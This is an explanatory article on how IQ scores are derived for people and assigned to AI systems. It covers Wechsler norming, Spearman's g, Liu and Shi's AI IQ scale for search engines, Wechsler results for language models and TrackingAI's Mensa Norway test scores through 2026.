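# AI IQ: how intelligence scores are given to AI systems and what they show

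## What is an IQ, and how does a person get one?

An AI IQ is a single-number rating of an AI system's intelligence, either on the scale psychologists use for people or on one matched to it. Academic researchers have proposed such ratings since at least 2015, a clinical psychologist worked one out for ChatGPT in 2023, and a website that opened in May 2026 publishes them for leading AI models. They are appealing because most people have a rough idea of what an IQ of 130 means, while few could interpret a score on a set of programming tasks. But a human IQ gets its meaning from a particular procedure for comparing people with one another, and an AI IQ is hard to judge without knowing that procedure.

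IQ, short for intelligence quotient, is a total score from a set of tests of reasoning, word knowledge, memory and speed. It shows where a person stands among people of about the same age who took the same test.

### From right answers to an IQ

The Wechsler scales, named after the American psychologist David Wechsler, have been the most popular IQ tests for the past half-century. The current version for adults, the WAIS-5, came out in August 2024. Its main score comes from seven subtests, listed in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024). In six of them, the test taker explains words, says what two things have in common, copies patterns with blocks, picks the weights that balance a pictured scale, repeats numbers in order from memory and copies symbols against the clock. The seventh consists of matrix items, puzzles in which the taker finds the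 rule behind a grid of figures and chooses the missing one.

The raw score on each subtest is the number of items answered correctly (some subtests give an extra point for a fuller answer). A raw score means little by itself, since 20 solved puzzles could be an excellent result or a poor one. So before releasing the test, the publisher gives it to a norm sample, a group of people whose results define the average. The WAIS-5 sample had 2,020 people aged 16 to 90, with 180 in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each band above that. The publisher chose them to match US census figures for sex, ethnicity, education and region.

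The conversion starts from the norm sample's mean and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around the mean. Subtract the mean from a person's score, divide by the standard deviation, and the result is z, the person's distance from average in standard deviations. Then

IQ = 100 + 15z.

Psychologists call a score of this kind a deviation IQ. On an invented test where the norm sample averages 40 points with a standard deviation of 8, someone with 48 points has z = 1 and an IQ of 115, and someone with 56 points has z = 2 and an IQ of 130. If scores follow the bell curve, about 84% of people fall below 115 and about 97.7% below 130. Scores follow this curve partly because publishers design their conversion tables to produce it.

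Real tests first convert each raw score into a scaled score, which has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 at each age. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) includes some of the conversion tables for the WISC-V, the Wechsler test for children. A child who has just turned six needs 31 or 32 points in Vocabulary for a scaled score of 19, and a child who has just turned ten needs 43 or 44. The examiner then adds up the scaled scores and looks up the IQ for that sum. In a sample *WISC-V Score Report*, the seven scaled scores add up to 67, compared with 70 for a child who is average on all seven, and the table gives an IQ of 97. That is z = −0.2, or the 42nd percentile. The same child scored 111 on the visual-spatial part and 82 on working memory, a gap of almost two standard deviations that the IQ of 97 does not show.

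The name "quotient" comes from an older method. Early testers worked out a child's mental age, meaning the age at which the average child does as well, divided it by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. An eight-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old had an IQ of 125. The method breaks down for adults because average performance stops rising with age, so a mental age of 50 has no clear meaning for a 40-year-old. The deviation IQ replaced the quotient but kept the name and the average score of 100.

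The score of 100 is the average for one group of people at one time, so it goes out of date. In the United States, scores have risen by about three IQ points a decade for roughly a century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. An average person today therefore scores above 100 on an old test. At that rate, the previous adult test, with norms from 2007 and 2008, would have given scores about five points too high by the time the WAIS-5 replaced it. But when 186 people took both versions, Winter and colleagues found a rise of only 1.2 points a decade, which makes the error nearer two points. The difference matters in American death-penalty cases, because the law forbids executing people with an intellectual disability, and professional guidelines for that diagnosis call for subtracting 0.3 points from a score for every year of the test's age.

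### The general factor

The usual justification for adding up scores for vocabulary, puzzles and symbol copying goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) tested how finely people, including pupils at a village school and a "high class" school, could tell apart sounds, lights and weights, and compared the results with estimates of their intelligence. People who did well on one measure tended to do well on the others. Later test makers found the same pattern across tasks as different as defining words and memorising digits.

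Spearman explained the pattern by a general factor, or g, which all the tests share. In the simplest form of his model, a person's score on any test is a × g plus something specific to that test, where a (the test's "loading") is how strongly the test depends on g. If g is the only thing the tests have in common, the correlation between two of them is the product of their loadings. For example, three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 will correlate at 0.48 (first and second), 0.40 (first and third) and 0.30 (second and third). A researcher works backwards from the correlations to find the loadings. Here, 0.48 × 0.40 ÷ 0.30 = 0.64, and the square root of 0.64 is the first test's loading, 0.8. A full-scale IQ is in effect an estimate of where a person stands on g.

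All these quantities come from comparing people, so one person's seven subtest scores alone can't produce a correlation or g. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, the general factor would vanish from the data even though everyone could still think. So g describes how people differ and is not itself a mechanism inside one head. Spearman hoped for more and titled one part of his paper "Universal Unity of the Intellective Function". The correlations cannot establish such a unity, because the same pattern would appear if each test drew on many small, separate abilities and any two tests shared some of them. According to the *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), psychologists broadly agree on a hierarchy with g at the top and more specific abilities below it, and the specific abilities improve predictions beyond what g gives. Researchers can run the same arithmetic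 on a collection of AI models, and the factor then describes differences between models.

### Reliability, validity and ceiling

Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result when someone repeats it. The WAIS-5 is very reliable. When 201 people took it twice, about 29 days apart, their two IQs correlated at 0.93. Its reliability coefficient, r, averages 0.97 across the age groups. The margin of error is based on the standard error of measurement, 15 × √(1 − r), which is 2.6 points when r is 0.97. An interval of about five points either side of the score should cover the person's true score 95 times in 100. The child with an IQ of 97 had a standard error of 3 and an interval from 91 to 103, so there is little basis for ranking that child below one with an IQ of 100.

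Validity is how far evidence supports the meaning people give to a score. If someone who began learning English last year takes an English vocabulary test twice and gets the same low score both times, the result is reliable, but it is poor evidence about the person's reasoning. Evidence of validity in one group applies to another only if the test measures the same thing in the same way in both, a condition called measurement invariance.

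A test's ceiling is the highest score it can give, so people whose abilities lie beyond it all get the same score. In the ordinary WISC-V tables, the highest scaled score is 19. A child who has just turned six gets a 19 in Vocabulary whether they earn 33 of the 54 possible points or all of them.

Scores near the top of the scale are also hard to calibrate because so few people reach them. An IQ of 145 is three standard deviations above the mean, and on a bell curve about one person in 740 scores higher. A norm sample of 2,020 should contain two or three such people, and a single age band of 180 will usually contain none. Among the 2,200 children in the WISC-V norm sample, only 16 reached 150 on any of the test's several composite scores. The top of a conversion table is therefore based on a handful of cases and on the largely untested assumption that scores this high still follow the bell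 curve.

Raiford and colleagues extended the score tables with the help of 108 highly gifted children, raising the limit for scaled scores to 28 and the limit for composite scores to 210. About 43% of the gifted group got a higher IQ with the new tables, and the group's best score rose from 156 to 162. But measurement becomes coarse at high scores. For a child who has just turned ten, 27 correct matrix items give a scaled score of 18, and each further item up to the 32nd adds two points. Two scaled points are two-thirds of a standard deviation, equivalent to ten IQ points on that subtest, and a single lucky guess can earn them. Raiford and colleagues also estimate that only one child in 20 million should have an IQ of 180 or more, so nobody can gather a norm sample for the top of the scale.

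### What a human IQ predicts

Much of the case for taking IQ seriously is that it predicts things outside the test. *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions* reports that ability test scores are consistently related to both academic and job performance. Researchers now openly dispute how strong the relationship with job performance is.

For years the standard figure for the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, put it at 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) limited to research from this century, covers 153 samples and 40,740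 people. Its average correlation is 0.16 as observed and 0.22 after corrections. At 0.22, differences in ability account for about 5% of the variation in performance. Workers with an IQ of 115 would on average land at about the 59th percentile for performance, and many would land well below the middle.

Much of the dispute concerns the corrections. Employers have performance data only for the people they hired, and if those people vary less in ability than the applicants did, the correlation among them comes out too low. Statisticians call this range restriction and adjust the figure upwards. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers took their adjustment from studies of applicants and applied it to studies of current staff. Studies of current staff make up about 80% of the total, and range restriction in them is usually small. Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran reject that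 premise, and *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* treats their critique as particularly strong. Both also signed a later rejoinder, *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), and the dispute remains unresolved.

How well IQ predicts job performance also seems to depend on how performance is measured. Most of these studies use supervisors' ratings, which *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, a sceptical review, warns against trusting. Defenders of the tests also use the weakness of ratings to support their case. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites the US Army's Project A, where general ability correlated at only 0.15 with a factor drawn from supervisors' and peers' ratings but at 0.65 with soldiering proficiency, both corrected for range restriction. *Meta-Analysis of the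 Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) reanalysed 630 samples and likewise found that the strength of the prediction depends on the measure of performance, and on how complex the job is. IQ seems to predict supervisors' ratings rather weakly, and may predict skill at the tasks themselves a good deal better.

### How AI systems have been given an IQ

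People have given machines scores of this kind in three ways. One is to build a new scale for machines. *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model* (2015) describes a bank of 600 questions, 40 for each of 15 abilities, ranging from answering a spoken sum to writing a short story around given keywords. Liu, Shi and Liu (2017) returned to the idea in *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence*.

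Another way is to give a machine a test made for people. In *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, published in Scientific American, Eka Roivainen, a psychologist at a Finnish hospital, describes typing in the questions from five verbal subtests of the WAIS, third edition. Roivainen left out the memory subtest and everything non-verbal, and arrived at a Verbal IQ of 155. On the bell curve, about one person in 8,000 scores that high. The norm sample for that edition had only 2,450 members, so the scoring tables are based on almost no data at that level. The same chatbot failed a riddle that asked for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children.

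The most recent way converts benchmark results into IQ points, without using an IQ test. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare AI systems. The website aiiq.org, whose launch VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) covered, uses this method. According to *AI Benchmarking Site Maps LLMs on a Human IQ Scale*, it combines 12 benchmarks in reasoning, programming, academic knowledge and mathematics. The conversion to IQ points relies on calibration curves that the site's creator designed, whereas the WAIS-5 relies on the results of 2,020 people. The site describes IQ as a metaphor.

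## How was an IQ first defined for machines?

The first detailed test called AI IQ began as a test of search engines. In 2014 Feng Liu, a computer scientist then at Beijing Jiaotong University, and Yong Shi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested Google, Baidu and some of their rivals with a set of questions. They called the result an IQ of internet applications, renamed it artificial intelligence IQ in 2015, and published a fuller account with Ying Liu in 2017. They hoped to inform the debate over whether AI threatens people with measurements, so they needed a test that both people and machines could take.

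In the Turing test, the best-known existing test of machine intelligence, a judge questions a hidden machine and tries to tell it from a person. Liu, Shi and Liu (2017), in *Three IQs of AI Systems and their Testing Methods*, object that this gives a verdict rather than a measure of how intelligent the machine is, and that the verdict depends heavily on who is judging.

### Four abilities and a weighted sum

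Their own test rests on what they call the standard intelligence model, a description meant to fit any intelligent system, living or built. It extends the von Neumann architecture, the 1945 plan for a computer with an arithmetic unit, a control unit, a memory, an input and an output. Liu and colleagues add a component that generates new knowledge and an outside store that many systems can share. They then reduce the whole to four abilities: taking in knowledge (I), giving it out (O), storing and mastering it (S) and creating it (C). The AI IQ of a system, Q, is

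Q = a·f(I) + b·f(O) + c·f(S) + d·f(C), with a + b + c + d = 100%.

Here f(I) is the system's score out of 100 for taking in knowledge, the other three scores measure the other three abilities in the same way, and a to d are the weights. *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model* divides the four abilities into 15 subtests.

| Ability | Weight | Subtests and their weights |
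|---|---|---|
| Taking in | 10% | text 3%, sound 3%, images 4% |
| Giving out | 10% | text 3%, sound 3%, images 4% |
| Storing | 15% | general knowledge 6%, translation 3%, calculation 6% |
| Creating | 65% | putting things in order 5%; association, creation, guessing, picking the odd one out and finding rules 12% each |

The weights come from the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. This produces agreement about what matters but can't show that the agreed figure is correct. The 65% weight for creating isn't based on test data, whereas Spearman's loadings are calculated from the correlations between people's scores.

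Most of the questions are easy for an adult. Liu lists some from the first run in *The Search Engine IQ Test based on the Internet IQ Evaluation Algorithm*. For calculation, the system has to multiply 25 by 4. For picking the odd one out, it has to choose from a snake, a tree, a tiger, a dog and a rabbit. In one question on finding rules, an employee goes home on 1 January, to a bar on 2 January, home on 3 January and so on, and the system has to say where he will probably be on 13 February. The answer is the bar, because he goes there on even-numbered days and 13 February is the 44th day of the year. Another odd-one-out question, with red, green, blue, golden, yellow and white, has no obvious right answer.

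In the 2015 version, the tester draws four questions for each subtest from the question bank. Each correct answer earns 25 marks, for a maximum of 100 per subtest. The system gets no marks for a question if it can't be entered, if the reply takes more than three minutes, or if the first result on the list is wrong. The rules award marks when the reply "matches with the answer", which suits arithmetic better than storytelling because it is unclear what would count as a match for a story about a student's dream.

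### The results of 2014 and 2016

The main 2014 ranking covers 50 search engines and three groups of people. Eighteen-year-olds scored 97, twelve-year-olds 84.5 and six-year-olds 55.5. Google had the highest score of the search engines at 26.5, ahead of two Chinese engines, Baidu and So, at 23.5 each. Nineteen engines scored exactly 6, the score a system would get for accepting text and replying in text but getting everything else wrong.

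*A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model* reports that the engines matched or beat the people on general knowledge, translation and calculation, but scored almost nothing on creating. Creating carries 65% of the weight, so it largely determines the ranking. A system with full marks for everything else and none for creating would score 35, about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

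By 2016 Google's score had risen to 47.28. Baidu had 32.92, Microsoft's Bing 31.98 and Apple's assistant Siri 23.94. Liu and colleagues conclude that the machines had improved a great deal in two years but still scored below a six-year-old.

The improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The 2016 table reuses the human scores from 2014, but the machine scores for the two years can't come from identical procedures. Under the 2014 rules, every question is worth between 0.75 and 3 points, in quarter-point steps, so a single test could not produce a score of 47.28 or 32.92. Either the questions or the weights had changed, or the 2016 figures are averages of several runs. Liu and colleagues do not explain which. Small gaps between scores mean little, since one more correct odd-one-out answer would have been worth three points under the 2014 rules. Baidu and Bing were less than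 one point apart in 2016.

### Why 97 is not an IQ of 97

Liu and Shi's "absolute IQ" is a weighted mark out of 100, like an exam result, and not an IQ in the psychologists' sense. HotHardware's *Google AI Boasts Much Higher IQ Than Microsoft Bing And Apple Siri* presented the scores as ordinary IQs, with Google at 47.28 just below a six-year-old at 55.5. It is still fair to compare those two scores with each other.

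On a deviation scale, the average six-year-old would get 100, and a child with 55.5 would be in roughly the lowest 0.15% of the age group. The 97 for eighteen-year-olds means that they got nearly everything right, not that they were slightly below average.

The highest possible score is 100, only three points above an ordinary eighteen-year-old's, so the scale can't show a machine far ahead of people. Liu and Shi wanted to plot AI scores year by year to see whether they would overtake human scores, but on this scale that would be hard to see even if it happened.

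They did also publish a "deviation IQ", with the formula

deviation IQ = 100 + (absolute IQ − mean) ÷ standard deviation.

This formula lacks the factor of 15 in the psychologists' version, so nearly all scores are close to 100. Eighteen-year-olds get 104.85 and the weakest search engines 99.46. The bigger problem is the comparison group, because the mean and standard deviation come from the 53 test takers, 50 of which are search engines. With the factor of 15 restored, the eighteen-year-olds would have an IQ of about 173, which reflects how badly search engines did in 2014.

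Some of the published figures also look wrong. Applying the formula to the absolute scores gives Google about 100.7, but the table lists 102.13, which is almost level with the six-year-olds' 102.39. The entries for Baidu, So and Sogou are also too high, while those for the people and the other engines fit the formula closely.

### How the weights can decide the winner

The example below gives invented marks to two imaginary systems. System A is a voice assistant that hears, speaks and looks things up very well but is poor at creating. System B handles speech and pictures less well but is better at working things out. One set of weights is the panel's, and the other counts all 15 subtests equally, much as the Wechsler scales add up their subtests. Under equal counting, taking in, giving out and storing get 20% each and creating gets 40%.

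| | Taking in | Giving out | Storing | Creating | Q, panel's weights | Q, equal subtests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 30 | 51 | 66 |
| System B | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 58 | 56 |

System B beats System A by seven points with the panel's weights but loses by ten with equal weights. Both sets of weights are reasonable. A buyer who wants a voice assistant would have good reason to prefer A, however much weight the panel gives creativity.

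A single subtest can also decide the order of a ranking, and the totals alone don't show this. In the first run of 2014, So scored 25, Baidu 24.25 and Google 21. Liu attributes Google's lower score mainly to its lack of a tool for entering images. The four-point gap between So and Google equals the weight of the image-input subtest in the published scale. In the larger ranking of the same year, Google placed ahead of both.

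### Seven grades, from stones to gods

Liu and colleagues also sort systems into seven grades, according to which of the four abilities are above zero and whether the system's knowledge can grow.

| Grade | Condition | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes in but gives nothing out, or the reverse | none in reality |
| 1 | exchanges no information with a human tester | stones, wooden sticks |
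| 2 | exchanges information; knowledge fixed; creates nothing | smart washing machines |
| 3 | as 2, but knowledge grows | home computers, mobile phones |
| 4 | as 3, and shares knowledge over a network | Google Brain, websites |
| 5 | as 4, and creates | human beings |
| 6 | all four abilities approach infinity | God, as an endpoint |

The grade is written as a function of the AI IQ, K = χ(Q), but it also depends on whether knowledge grows or can be shared, which Q does not measure. Two systems with the same AI IQ can therefore belong in different grades. The order of the lowest grades is also odd, because a device that could take in information but not reply would rank below a stone.

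The most prominent system they graded was AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. They graded it by argument and gave it no AI IQ. A program that accepts only Go moves would score zero under the 2014 rules, since nobody could enter the questions. AlphaGo played against people and stored data, which met the conditions for grade two. Its developers kept improving it through training, which met the conditions for grade three. It ran on many networked processors, but Google had not let it accept challenges online, so Liu and colleagues gave it grade three rather than grade four.

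They judged that AlphaGo fell short of grade five because it created nothing. They argued that it had learned from human data and chose its moves by rules that people had set. Its games were new, but they did not consider that enough to show creativity. A program could multiply random pairs of large numbers 361 times, once for each point on a Go board, and produce a list that nobody had ever seen, yet no one would call it creative. They would have been more willing to credit AlphaGo with innovation if it had gathered its own data, programmed itself and improved by playing simulated games without human help.

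The argument about random numbers is partly convincing, but it doesn't fit the rest of the scheme. The test measures creating by whether a system correctly answers questions about odd ones out, associations and number patterns, regardless of how it arrived at the answers. If the 2014 weights still applied in 2016, Google's score of 47.28 includes at least 12 points for creating, because everything else adds up to 35 at most. Grade five requires only that f(C) be above zero, so this result would place the Google search engine there with human beings, yet the scheme lists websites among its examples of grade four.

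The same split appears with a present-day language model. It takes in and gives out text, its developers extend its knowledge with new versions and web search, and it works over a network. It can also write a story from five keywords, so f(C) is above zero and the stated conditions put it in grade five. The reasoning used for AlphaGo would leave it in grade four, because it also learned from human data and runs a procedure that people designed. A model with no web search, memory between conversations or further updates fits none of the grades, because its fixed knowledge matches grade two but its ability to create matches grade five. The grades separate a washing machine from a phone well enough, but for the systems people now argue about, the grade depends on what counts as creating, and the scheme uses two different standards for that.

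### Three IQs, and the later work

*Three IQs of AI Systems and their Testing Methods* splits the score according to its purpose. The general IQ is the original one, which treats people and machines as equals. The service IQ rates a product by how well it serves its user, on matters such as connecting to the internet, reporting its own faults and finding power to recharge itself. The value IQ takes price into account:

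value IQ = service IQ ÷ price × 100.

A speaker with a service IQ of 60 that costs $200 has a value IQ of 30. At $100, its value IQ would be 60. The figure changes with the currency, and a free chatbot has no value IQ because the formula would divide by zero. Liu and colleagues also add abilities to the general test, such as recognising emotions, telling friends from enemies and moving to a given place. They leave the weights for the new list blank and report no service or value IQ for any product.

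*Flight Model* (2024), a preprint that continues this research and extends it to consciousness, uses the same scale and formula, with weights again set by experts using the Delphi method. The question bank now has 320 questions, 48 of which were given to 23 "agents", including people of different ages, large language models and household devices. A sparrow, a dog and a piece of memory alloy (a metal that returns to its original shape) could not take the test and received a score of "greater than 0". The preprint reports that current AI systems show intelligence "close to adult human levels", and it counts articles written by language models as a form of creation. By this measure, machines went from trailing a six-year-old to roughly matching an adult in eight years. If adults still score near 100, as eighteen-year-olds did in 2014, the adult level is also about the highest the scale allows.

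Later papers move away from a fixed test. *Generalized Agent Theory from First Principles* (2025) adds a fifth ability, control over the other four, and lets the weights vary with the task and purpose of the assessment. This is a sensible answer to the problem of systems A and B, but a system no longer has a single AI IQ. The same paper also applies the theory to physics and the universe as a whole. In *The Minimal Complete Architecture of Agents*, Liu, Liu and Lv similarly try to find one definition that covers living things, AI and observers in physics.

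## What do AI models score on IQ tests made for people?

Unlike Liu and Shi's scale, IQ tests made for people come with results from a large sample of people, so a tester can compare a machine's score with theirs. Testers have mainly used two of these tests on language models. Psychologists gave models parts of the Wechsler adult scale in 2023 and 2024. Since 2024, the American journalist Maxim Lott has also given models an online puzzle test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. Most models did very well on the verbal parts of the Wechsler scale from the start. Nearly all of them failed badly on picture puzzles in 2024, but by September 2026 two models were getting every item on the Mensa test right.

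### A verbal IQ of 155

Eka Roivainen, whose Scientific American article reported the verbal IQ of 155, tested ChatGPT in March 2023. A typical Vocabulary question asks what "gadget" means. "A thing like my phone" earns one point, and "a small device or tool for a specific task" earns two. ChatGPT's definitions were detailed enough for full marks. It also got the top score on general knowledge and on Similarities, where a question might ask how Harry Potter and Bugs Bunny are alike, and it solved all the arithmetic problems.

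Scoring rules like these reward long answers. Roivainen once took the test and attributes his lower score mainly to brevity. ChatGPT's explanations were so long that he began using the button that stops its output. Its score of 155 is probably due in part to the length of its answers. Klein and Kovacs (2024), in *The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test*, used a vocabulary test with fixed answer options, so long answers could not raise the score. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot outperformed about 95% of people on it, which corresponds to an IQ of about 125. The two tests also differ in other ways, so the 30-point gap is only a rough guide to the effect of long answers.

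Roivainen had only a verbal score, but he noted that verbal and full-scale IQ are highly correlated in the norm sample and concluded that ChatGPT appeared very intelligent by human standards. That conclusion follows only if abilities are correlated in a chatbot as they are in people. The riddle about Sebastian's children gave a reason to doubt this, because ChatGPT replied that it could not tell which Sebastian he meant.

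### Ten models on the Wechsler scale

By 2024 some models could process pictures, so researchers could check that assumption. Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic most of the WAIS-IV, the edition before the current one. They turned each item into a prompt, with the instructions from the test manual. Two clinical psychologists marked the answers and settled unclear cases together. They then converted the raw scores using the norms for people aged 25 to 29, which gave each model up to three index scores on the IQ scale.

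The models took a modified version of the test given to people. The researchers replaced Block Design, which requires moving real cubes, with Figure Weights (choosing the shapes that balance a scale). They also left out all the processing-speed subtests because they saw no way to give them faithfully. A full-scale IQ requires a processing-speed score, so they did not calculate one. They removed offers to read a problem again, because models tended to ask for the repeat instead of answering. They left in words such as "Listen", and some models replied that they were text-based and could not hear.

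| Model | Verbal comprehension (percentile) | Working memory (percentile) | Perceptual reasoning (percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 143 (99.8) | 139 (99.5) | text only |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 (99) | 150 (>99.9) | 50 (<0.1) |
| GPT-4o | 141 (99.7) | 150 (>99.9) | 58 (0.3) |
| Gemini Nano | 89 (23) | 95 (37) | text only |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 132 (98) | 139 (99.5) | text only |
| Gemini Advanced | 134 (99) | 150 (>99.9) | text only |
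| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 (82) | 139 (99.5) | 50 (<0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 (99.7) | 145 (99.9) | 52 (<0.1) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 (99) | 150 (>99.9) | 50 (<0.1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 (99.9) | 145 (99.9) | 81 (10) |

The working-memory scores are the least informative of the three. In Digit Span, the examiner reads out up to nine digits and the person repeats them from memory. A model can copy the digits from its prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that this sort of conversion to text gave models an advantage. All ten models repeated nine digits, as do 17.5% of people in their late twenties. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) compares people's scores with and without a written record in a search game, where players have to avoid reopening boxes they have already found empty. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out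 of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see the full history.

Reordering the digits is a fairer task for a machine, and it separated the smallest model from the rest. Gemini Nano, which Google designed to run on small devices, repeated nine digits forwards but only three backwards. It failed every item that mixed letters and numbers.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the group, scored 143 on verbal comprehension, higher than both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The small models did do worse, but this result contradicts the claim in the study's abstract that smaller and older versions consistently did. The index comes from only three subtests, and one extra scaled point on any of them raises it by about two points. The gaps between these high scores can therefore depend on a few word definitions, and perhaps on how fully a model writes them out.

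The main finding is that the models scored poorly on the perceptual index. Three of the six models that accept images scored 50, the lowest possible score, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached the 10th percentile. Their verbal scores were 64 to 89 points higher, a gap that at most about 0.2% of the norm sample would show. GPT-4o, for example, scored 141 on the verbal index and 58 on the perceptual one. Roivainen's inference from verbal to general ability therefore fails for these models.

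Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suggest that gradual improvement might not close this gap, and that models may need separate machinery for vision. Their data give some reason to doubt this. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the same year, scores on both Matrix Reasoning and Figure Weights rose from the bottom 0.1% of people, to the 25th percentile and the 50th percentile respectively. But scores on Visual Puzzles and Picture Completion barely changed.

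### Newer models on similar tasks

All these models are now out of date. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) returned to the question in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, but their Wechsler table again covers only models from 2024. They gave newer models 428 new questions modelled partly on the Wechsler subtests. No norm sample of people has taken these questions, so the results are percentages of correct answers, not IQs.

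AI models have become much better at solving visual puzzles. On pattern puzzles with five options, where guessing gives 20%, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 29% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 80%. On problems about balancing scales shown in pictures, scores rose from 31% to 97%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also got 97% when the same kind of problem was written in words, so the gap between words and pictures had closed on this task.

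The abstract nevertheless describes one visual skill, finding what is missing from a picture, as largely stagnant. That fits the models up to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 53%, the same as Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each later model scored higher than the one before, up to 80% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Current models would almost certainly do much better on the perceptual part of the WAIS-IV than those of 2024, but it is unknown by how many IQ points.

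### How TrackingAI gives the Mensa test

Lott's test has a longer and more recent record. Mensa Norway's online test has 35 matrix items, each with six possible answers, and people have 25 minutes to complete it. The British psychologist John Raven designed the first puzzles of this kind in 1936. The Mensa test contains only these puzzles, so it corresponds to one Wechsler subtest, Matrix Reasoning, and does not measure vocabulary or memory.

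Lott first gave the models the test's pictures, and in early 2024 every model failed. Google's Gemini Advanced answered the first and easiest item by inventing equations such as A + B = C, although the puzzle involved no arithmetic. But Lott noticed that GPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about figures it had misread. He wanted to know how much of the failure came from bad vision and how much from bad reasoning, so he wrote the whole test out in words. His website, TrackingAI, now uses the following procedure.

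1. Text models get Lott's description of each puzzle. He aimed for enough detail that a blind reader could in principle reconstruct the drawing.
2. Vision models get the original picture. TrackingAI lists them as separate entries, so one model can have two scores.
3. When a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI repeats the prompt up to ten times, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*.
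4. TrackingAI converts the raw score to an IQ.
5. Lott repeats the test every week on more than 30 models and publishes the average of each model's latest seven runs. In the first round, in March 2024, each model took the test only twice.

The conversion turns out to be simple. Lott worked out that each item was worth three IQ points near the bottom of Mensa Norway's scale, and the known pairs of raw score and IQ all fit one straight line:

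IQ = 46 + 3 × raw score.

On this line, 18 right answers give an IQ of 100, and every five more add one standard deviation, or 15 points. For example, 13 right answers give 85 and 34 give 148. Reaching 130, Mensa's entry mark, takes 28 right answers.

The Mensa Norway test only gives scores from 85 (13 right answers) to 145 (33 right answers). Lott extended the scale below 85 because several early models scored lower. Random guessing on the 35 questions, which have six options each, gets 5.8 right on average. That corresponds to an IQ of 63.5, which is effectively the zero point. A score of 64 on this test therefore doesn't mean that a model reasons like a person with an IQ of 64.

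### From guessing to full marks

| Date | Model | IQ | Items right, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | the weakest models | 64 | 6 |
| March 2024 | GPT-4 | 85 | 13 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | just over 100 | 18 or 19 |
| September 2024 | o1 | 121 | 25 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 30 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 | 33 to 34 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 150 | 34 to 35 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 151 | 35 |

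In this table, the formula was used to calculate o1's IQ from its raw score, and the raw scores of Claude 3, o3 and the GPT-5 models from their IQs. GPT-6 Astra took the test using the pictures, while the scores before it are for puzzles described in words.

Scores jumped in September 2024 because OpenAI's o1 used a new method, working through a problem before answering by trying out steps and checking them. Other developers soon adopted the same approach. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that o1 got 25 items right, and that Lott then expected the first scores above 140 in 2026. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* lists GPT-5.2 Thinking at 141 and GPT-5.2 Pro at 147 in December 2025, a little sooner than he expected. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported a score of 150 the following spring. An average of 150 means about one wrong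 answer in every three complete runs.

NetEase's Chinese report *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (26 September 2026) states that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 151 on a Mensa test in seven consecutive runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 145. No later model can score higher than 151, because that score means every item was answered correctly.

Attempts to project the trend fail because of that limit. In *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, Jaš fitted a straight line to the best scores from May 2024 to September 2025, which reached 160 by May 2026 and 170 by September 2026. Nobody can score 170 on this test. The line was probably also too steep, because it starts at about 80 in May 2024, although Claude 3 had already scored above 100 two months earlier.

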